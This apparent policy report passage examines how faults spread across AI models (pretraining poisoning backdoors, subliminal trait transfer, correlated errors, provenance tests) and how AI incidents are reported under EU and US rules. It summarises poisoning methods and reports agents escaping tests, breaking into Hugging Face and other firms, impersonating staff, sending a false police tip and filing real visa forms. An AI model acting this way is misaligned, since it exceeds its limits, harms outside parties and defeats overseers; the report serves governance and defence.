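If a model wrongly treats an open heater casing as safe, every company that sends it a similar question can get the same bad advice. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated what a shared model could do to job applicants in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all 20 used the same model, they would pick the same people, and 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% still got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit, so the 20% isn't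 a measure of error alone.

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so a new model can inherit a fault its developer doesn't know about. Later training can weaken the fault. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted biased text, such as text favouring one aircraft maker over another, in the pretraining data of small models and then fine-tuned the models on clean instructions. About 40% of the bias survived in the smallest model (65 million weights), but less than 15% survived in one with 709 million. Finding no fault in one descendant therefore doesn't show that its parent or the parent's other descendants are free of it. The developer of an open-weight model can warn users about a fault but can't recall the copies they have downloaded.

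### Faults in shared training data

Developers who never share model weights with each other may still train on the same web pages. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplies 97% of the documents in the open training set Dolma 3 and every document in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

A small amount of bad data can be enough to plant a fault in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The training data included documents in which random text followed a trigger phrase. These were meant to plant a "backdoor", a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does, in this case writing gibberish.

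The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 of these documents, but not with 100. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents contained about 420,000.

The number 250 is not a general law. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a second backdoor, one that made the model switch from English to German. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to bad data depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), attacks succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights. The largest commercial models are far bigger than any of these, and nobody has published the same experiment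 on one.

Ordinary evaluations are likely to miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. But once someone finds the trigger, the same reaction to it in two models is excellent evidence that they share a source. Two models are unlikely to react to an arbitrary phrase in the same way unless they learned to from related data or one descends from the other.

### Traits passed on through generated data

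The habit of mentioning goblins may have spread to later OpenAI models through text that earlier ones wrote, where a search could find the word. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass between models through data that never mentions it, which they called "subliminal learning". Their study has since been published in *Nature*.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it:

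1. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt telling it that it loved, for example, pandas.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of random numbers and discarded any answer that was not a properly formatted list.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these answers.
4. They fine-tuned a control student on numbers from a copy of the model without the system prompt.
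5. They asked both students for their favourite animal.

Students based on the model Qwen2.5-7B picked up several of the preferences. The largest effects involved politicians. A student whose teacher loved Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students named elephants, dogs and tigers *less* often after learning from teachers that loved those animals. Another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

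A simple classifier could barely distinguish the teacher's numbers from the control's, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An investigator who read the training data would probably find nothing wrong, so the most useful record is which model generated the data.

Researchers disagree about how widely this happens. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between independently initialised models. This is possibly because, when both start from the same weights, learning to imitate the teacher's numbers also makes the student more like the teacher in other ways.

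Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 9%.

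In Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, by contrast, a small model picked up traits even when all its weights were trained. The effect also crossed between different models, though it was much weaker. The researchers counted the students whose preference for the target animal was stronger than that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
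|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that traits did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. If a model has picked up a strong trait from generated data that doesn't mention that trait, investigators should therefore look first at teacher models that share its base model.

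*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students also acquired learned abilities and backdoors in this way, which can be more serious than a favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to read inherited traits from the change in a student's weights, so investigators who have the weights from before and after fine-tuning may be able to identify such a trait without seeing the data.

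### Software packages and bills of materials

A bug in a popular package for running models can cause the same error in models that have no weights or data in common. This is often the easiest shared cause to test for, because investigators can run the same weights on different software. They still have to find the other products that use the package.

They can do that with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the packages in a product and their versions. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published with partners in other countries, sets out what every SBOM should contain. One of those partners, ASD's ACSC in Australia (2026), notes that SBOMs for AI systems and cloud services may need additional entries.

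In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed entries for component lists of AI systems. The entries describe the list itself, the whole system, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. A model's entry includes its name, version and producer, and a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of a file such as the weights. If the heater company and its competitors published these lists, anyone could search them for a faulty package or snapshot.

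Tracing a fault through a model's ancestry would be harder. The G7 proposal has a field for software that derives from other software, but it puts the models used for fine-tuning or distillation (training on another model's outputs) in a general description, together with capabilities and limitations. Two companies could describe the same parent model differently, and a search might find only one of the descriptions. The hash doesn't help, because any fine-tuning changes it. API customers can't calculate it anyway, because they don't have the weights.

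A recall also requires finding every product that contains a faulty part, but a bill of materials lists the parts of a single product. The heater company's list would include the AI model it uses, but the model's developer would not automatically learn about the heater company. Developers can list "known derivative models", which leaves out the ones they don't know about. The entries are also voluntary, and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects them to change (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

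### Testing whether one model descends from another

A company may not know its model's real parent, or may have a reason to conceal it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' outputs. Investigators send the same random prompts to the suspected descendant, the suspected parent and a set of unrelated control models. They choose prompts with no obvious continuation, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be". They count how often each other model's first token matches the suspected descendant's. If the suspected parent matches significantly more often than every control does, investigators conclude that the two are related.

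On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. In a similar mix of models containing 100 true descendants, investigators could expect to find 80 to 90, along with roughly four to ten false matches. False matches can occur when two developers train on similar data. The test assumes that nobody has altered the model specifically to evade it.

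Other tests of outputs are better at identifying a model's family than its exact base model. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranked the true base model among the top two of 33 candidates in all five cases, but first in only one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assigned 59.5% of models to the right family, compared with 18.4% by chance.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep similar training data from causing false matches. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the parent's developer shuffled its data, an independent model would remember the documents from late in the parent's training better only by chance, even if it trained on exactly the same data. A descendant may still remember them better because of the parent's training. The researchers tested more than 40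 fine-tuned models. In all but six, the link to the parent's training order was strong enough that an unrelated model would show it by chance at most about once in 100 million tests. The test requires the parent's training order, so outsiders can't run it on most commercial models without the developer's help.

It is easier to tell whether two models are related when the weights of both are available. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair. *modelDNA* (2026) uses weights to check whether a model really descends from the parent its publisher declared, which could catch errors in a bill of materials.

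A fine-tuned model may have inherited a fault from its parent, or its developer may have introduced the fault during fine-tuning. Investigators therefore have to test the parent for the fault as well as show that the model descends from it.

### A common cause or a coincidence

Suppose two heater companies use models from different developers, and both assistants tell customers to open the casing. Both models may have learned the advice from the same forum posts. But each company may instead have written its own bad instruction, or language models may tend to get this question wrong.

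Kim and colleagues measured how often different models make the same mistake. They took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and checked whether they had picked the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

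Models from the same developer agreed more often, by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X, made by the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. An investigator would have good reason to run a descent test on such a pair.

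A typical match is much weaker evidence. Two closely related Llama models on Helm gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. If unrelated models typically do so 60% of the time, a matching error is only about 1.6 times as likely between closely related models (0.97 ÷ 0.60). An investigator who assumed that models choose wrong answers at random would get 2.9 (0.97 ÷ 0.33) and be too confident.

Some questions are also harder than others for all models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards and accounted for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

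This correction can also hide a common cause. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has learned the same error, the question looks hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors seemed independent. The correlation appeared once they added models from other companies. Investigators therefore need a varied set of comparison models, and preferably an independent measure of difficulty.

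Shared errors can have other ordinary explanations too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors in models' numerical estimates and considered similar training text, the questions themselves and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. It ruled out the answer key as the main cause but could not separate the effects of the other two.

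The correlation between two models' errors on one task may not hold on another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 on a different set of questions.

Correlated errors also affect investigators who use one model to grade another's answers, because the grader may have the same fault. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

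*P*(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims will be accepted by both. With a correlation of 0.36, that share is about 4.2%, and with 0.26 it is about 3.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those average correlations within and between model families, using one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. Choosing a second model from another family only slightly lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading judgements, the share rose slightly. An investigator gains more from choosing an accurate grader than from choosing one from a different family. Investigators should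 also have people check a sample of the answers on which the models agree.

To find out whether the two heater companies' failures have a common cause, investigators can exchange parts between the products. They run each company's prompt and code with the other company's model, and both models without either prompt, enough times to compare failure rates:

| Result | Most likely explanation | Next step |
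|---|---|---|
| Both models give the advice without either prompt | A fault in both models, though not necessarily from one source | Test for descent and search for common training data |
| The advice appears only with the companies' prompts, whichever model they use | The prompts | Compare the instructions and ask whether both companies copied them from the same template |
| The advice appears with only one of the models, whichever prompt it gets | A fault in that model, and a separate cause in the other product | Investigate the two products separately |
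| The advice stops when the same weights and prompts run on other software | A package or setting in the serving stack | Search bills of materials for other users of the package |

The fault can also have more than one cause. Both models may have learned from the same forum posts that opening the casing is fine, but give that advice only when an instruction stops them from recommending a technician. Each company could then fix its own product by deleting the instruction, but the next company to write a similar one would have the same failure.

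## What must be reported, to whom and how fast

If one company reported this failure, the next company to write such an instruction could avoid it. But the laws on reporting AI incidents probably wouldn't require a heater company to report anything, because they apply mostly to developers of the most capable models, and only after a few severe kinds of harm.

### The rules side by side

As of early December 2026, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are the only main rules that are both binding and in force. Developers can comply with Article 55 by following the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The newest US guidance, also voluntary, is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity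 agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

| Rule and status | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Causal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not specified, but the report covers possible corrective measures |
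| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers that signed it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | As for Article 55 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Root-cause analysis, at the latest in a final report 60 days after the incident is resolved |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 at the earliest) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The provider must investigate |
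| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | None, only a short description |
| New York's RAISE Act (from the start of 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None, only a short description |
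| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Control incident or near miss | Affected parties, government and the public | None that binds | Root-cause analysis and an after-action report |
| White House demand (October 2026) | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Federal officials, through a process still in design | Immediately | None stated |

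The definitions of the triggers matter more than the deadlines. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a "serious incident" under the AI Act must directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so near misses don't count.

California law defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law reserves for disasters such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring,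 in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. This counts even if it causes no harm, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The two regimes also require very different information. Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires only "relevant information", so most of the detail comes from the Code and the Commission's November 2025 reporting template. A first report under the Code gives the chain of events, the model involved and the response so far. The developer then updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and adds a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguard that failed. A Californian report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, which is probably not enough information for an official to warn another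 developer.

Under the US agencies' practices, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator has set, even if no one outside the company is affected. The agencies treat actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, since an attacker directed them, so a case like EchoLeak would fall under ordinary cybersecurity guidance.

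The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. However, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when a model breaks out of its limits.

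### The Hugging Face test

Whether an incident must be reported depends heavily on how the rules define a reportable incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped an internal test broke into Hugging Face. GovAI reports that Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

Going by its wording, California's law fairly clearly did not require OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far short of a catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the law's definition. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, set a faster deadline of 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, so that deadline would not have applied to this incident.

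EU law is less clear on whether the incident had to be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did but that future ones may not. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably excludes the incident, since it led to none of the four results the definition lists. The Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code gives developers five days to report one, but neither can widen the Act's definition. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents at all.

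The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the office judged voluntary disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, including OpenAI's notification, insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The requests to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, although a request for information is a milder step.

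A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but informal contact doesn't give officials a standard set of facts to compare with future incidents.

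### When the clock starts

In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months.

Seven to thirteen weeks of that delay passed between the tip and its detection, depending on the exact dates, and probably less than three weeks between detection and notification. SB 53 and the Code both start their deadlines when the developer discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved. Even under a 24-hour rule, therefore, the police would have been notified in late September at the earliest, and by then officers could already have spent two months on a false lead.

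A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company little reason to look for problems. US recall law handles this better, because a carmaker has five working days to report a defect from when it knew or *should have known* of it. Applied to AI, the same wording would let a regulator ask why Anthropic's monitoring had missed a message to the police for so long. It would also lead to arguments about what monitoring a reasonable developer would have had, and the industry has no settled standard yet.

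In the other cases, more of the known delay came after detection. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but waited a month before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

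OpenAI's mistake is easy to understand, since a company that reports early may have to correct itself in public. The usual solution is to report the incident first and explain its cause later. For severe AI incidents, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) suggests that companies file a short report soon after discovery and amend it as they learn more, as airlines already do.

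Detection is harder to legislate for. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The US agencies accordingly advise developers to open a channel for outside reports. Such a channel would help a company like Hugging Face, which noticed its own intruder, but it would have done little for the Philadelphia police, who had no obvious way to know that a model had written the tip.

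In another episode that Anthropic disclosed in October, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

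Neither episode comes close to meeting California's definition. Both look like control incidents under the US agencies' practices, which list unauthorised communications with outside parties as an example. The agencies published those practices only after the episodes, however. A report on the visa forms that covered only the harm would omit the fact most useful to other developers, which is that the practice version failed to load. Their own test environments may fail in the same way.

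"Notification" can also refer to different recipients. Article 55 and SB 53 require reports to authorities, so a developer could comply with both and never tell the victim. The US agencies list affected parties, government and the public as separate recipients, but their recommended practices aren't binding. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that these practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Data-breach laws in every US state, by contrast, require businesses to tell people when a breach releases their personal information, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. Those laws usually wouldn't apply to the reported attacks by AI agents, because most of the attacks exposed no personal data.

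### Seven choices

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system in terms of seven choices. The table shows these choices for SB 53 and for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary scheme alongside the compulsory accident reports to the NTSB.

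| Choice | Options | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Some of both |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders, governments | Pilots and other aviation staff to NASA | Developers, and members of the public, to the state's emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security, rights | Safety | Safety, and security if someone gets hurt |
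| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential, then removed | Known to the state |
| What happens next | Sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Anonymised reports and hazard warnings | Anonymised annual summaries, and penalties for failing to report |

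Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because someone who expects a fine is unlikely to volunteer a mistake. California's SB 53 is meant to serve both. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and let government check companies' claims. Wei and Heim would probably advise California to add a second, voluntary channel rather than use one system for both purposes.

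Who receives the reports also matters. The FAA chose NASA to run its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because NASA does not regulate airlines. People who report incidents trust the system, and it has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. Copying this arrangement for AI might not be enough to get companies to take part. The US railways' Confidential Close Call Reporting System also sends its reports to NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

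AI developers may well behave more like the railways, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data. Aviation's other voluntary programmes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Aviation reports cover a single industry, whereas a fault in one general-purpose model could appear in hospitals, schools and heater manuals.

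Pesticide reporting is a closer comparison on that last point. Farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies each hold part of the information about who was poisoned and by what, so the United States collects reports from all of them. In the case of the heater assistant, a hospital that treats electric shocks might notice a pattern before any AI company does.

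Gailmard and colleagues propose two tiers of reporting. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, while users, deployers and others could voluntarily report anything less serious. Regulators would expand the compulsory list as they learned which reports were useful. The researchers also want existing agencies to receive reports in their own fields, so the FDA, which already understands medical devices, would receive reports about faulty AI ones. Dividing reports among agencies risks duplication. In US cybersecurity, Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

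Some evidence from data breaches suggests that reporting mandates change companies' behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that compulsory reporting to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

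### Near misses and low thresholds

Serious harm is rare in most industries, so a reporting system limited to it collects little information. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. The summer's breakouts revealed serious weaknesses in how developers contain agents, but none would have had to be reported under a rule that covered only injuries.

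Some organisations publish such cases even when no rule requires it. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in October in which the company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for benchmark answers that did not exist, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one twice. Nobody was harmed, and both organisations published accounts.

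Neely thinks each was open because it knew the other would publish. If so, voluntary reporting works best when the affected party already knows what happened. The false police tip is the opposite case, since only Anthropic could have revealed its source.

The main argument against a low threshold is that it would produce too many reports. A near miss between two aircraft is a distinct event that somebody usually sees, whereas an AI agent may attempt something outside its limits and be blocked in a small fraction of its runs. If that happened in 0.1% of a million runs a day, a developer would have to send the government 1,000 reports daily. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad criteria can make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, which is partly why they prefer to start with a narrow list.

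Reporting rules can also be too vague. The US agencies define a near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, and two honest engineers could disagree about whether a blocked network request qualifies. Less honest companies could exploit that ambiguity. When NHTSA's requirements for defect documents were unclear, according to Wei and Heim, carmakers gave misleading answers and denied that defects were safety-related. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same defects.

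As with the public catalogues, a count of near misses means little without the number of runs. The developer with the best monitoring could also look the most dangerous, because it would detect more of its near misses.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests a reporting requirement that doesn't depend on harm. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a structured argument, with evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable threat to national security. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. For example, if the developer had claimed that the model could not help an amateur find software vulnerabilities, it would have to report an amateur who found one with the model's help, even if the attack failed. But the developer writes the claims, so it could reduce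 what it must report by making them vague. The proposal covers only publicly deployed models, which leaves out the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Aviation's approach seems more practical because the rules list the events operators must report, so operators don't have to decide what counts as a near miss. A list for AI could include any case where an agent enters an outside system without permission, messages an outsider against its instructions, or disables its own monitoring. Developers could report blocked attempts at these actions as monthly totals, along with the number of runs.

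### Confidentiality and safe harbours

Hoefer sees a risk that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use candid reports, the same legal risk McGregor saw in companies' internal records. Wei and Heim find that fear of liability is among the most common reasons people give for not reporting, and in one survey 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports.

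Confidentiality addresses part of this fear and keeps descriptions of unpatched weaknesses away from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the regulator's work. Researchers have used the FDA's public database of drug reactions to find dangers that officials had missed, so Gailmard and colleagues recommend publishing anonymised data. Reports about AI are harder to anonymise than reports about drugs or pilots, because there are so few frontier developers. If a summary said that agents had escaped from a test and entered a model-hosting company, readers could identify the developer even if it wasn't named.

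A safe harbour goes further and limits the penalties for those who report. Gailmard and colleagues would protect companies that report promptly and openly, except in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct. The EU offers much less. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether even that will hold in practice. The Commission's position also doesn't stop a regulator from acting on the facts in the report.

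The US government seems to be moving towards stronger protection for companies that report incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, says that the Super Intelligence Force advised agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. This would reverse the tone of October's demand. Advice to agencies would not bind courts, so people harmed by a model could presumably still sue.

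The best argument against safe harbours is that they can reward the wrong party. ASRS mainly protects individuals, such as a pilot who would otherwise risk a suspended licence for admitting an error. A developer, by contrast, is a company that chose its own safeguards and may have saved money on them. If reporting gave it immunity, it could release a poorly tested model and escape penalties by reporting the failures afterwards.

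The NTSB's rules suggest a narrower legal protection, since they keep the board's conclusions out of damages suits but leave the facts available. A law could stop plaintiffs from using a developer's own root-cause analysis while letting them obtain the logs. The protection could also lapse if the developer waited more than a few days after discovering an incident to report it, which would encourage developers to report quickly as well as candidly. Some companies would still write down less than they should, because no safe harbour covers every lawsuit.

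### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September brief, written before the US agencies published their practices, responds to the Hugging Face incident and others like it. Each of its recommendations would fill a real gap, but each also has a cost:

| Recommendation | Where it would help | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Breakouts that injure nobody | Nobody has agreed a definition, and officials could drown in reports |
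| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Hugging Face, the police tip, the visa forms | Developers might run fewer or gentler tests |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | Cases where the developer chooses what to examine | Few outsiders have the skills, and they would need access to trade secrets |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Victims who see only network traffic | Tracking agents can mean tracking their users, and criminals will evade it |
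| Specify what data developers must preserve | Incidents that someone reports after routine deletion | Stored conversations can leak |
| Pilot safe harbours | Companies that delay for fear of lawsuits | Negligent companies may escape penalties |
| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | Faults that other developers may also have | Regulators may lack the staff to judge a repair, and details can help attackers |

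The objection to reporting test incidents deserves the most attention, because developers run tests to provoke bad behaviour and a reporting duty could punish those who look hardest. One of California's definitions therefore excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. A better rule might be to require a report when the effects leave the test environment. A model's attack on a simulated company would then be treated as a test result, but an attack on a real company or a message to a real police department would be reported, because it affects people who never agreed to take part.

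Keeping records and reporting early also depend on each other. If a customer's agent, rather than a model under test, had sent the police tip, a developer that kept logs for 30 days would have deleted the record well before late September. Even if it reported within 24 hours of discovery, the developer could then have told the police that it was responsible, but not why its model sent the tip.

All seven recommendations concern frontier developers, but even better rules for those companies would miss some incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer would have logs of such an attack, and the attacker would be unlikely to report it. The first reports would have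 to come from the owners of the infected machines, and neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires them to report.

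## Who investigates, and the bodies proposed

After someone reports an AI incident, the company whose model failed usually examines the evidence. The three alternatives are outsiders whom the developer invites, a regulator with legal powers, and a standing investigation board like the NTSB, which several people have proposed for AI.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Power to compel | Publication |
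|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Everything it kept, including weights and training data | None | Over its own staff only | Whatever it chooses |
| Invited outsiders | What the developer agrees to show them | Partial, since they reach their own conclusions on the developer's terms | None | Usually after the developer removes confidential material |
| A regulator | What the law lets it demand | Separate from the company, but partly responsible for the rules that failed | Yes, backed by fines or courts | Often little until a case ends |
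| A standing board | Depends on the law that creates it | Separate from both company and regulator | Yes, if the law grants subpoenas | A public report |

### What a developer finds on its own

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic responded by searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, reports three cases in which Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems during tests.

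That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some relevant ones. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was about to investigate the incidents. The missing transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked as if they might involve internet access, and found no other case as serious. The company had a strong reason to search properly the first time, since it was about to publish the results, but it discovered the mistake only after an outside organization requested evidence.

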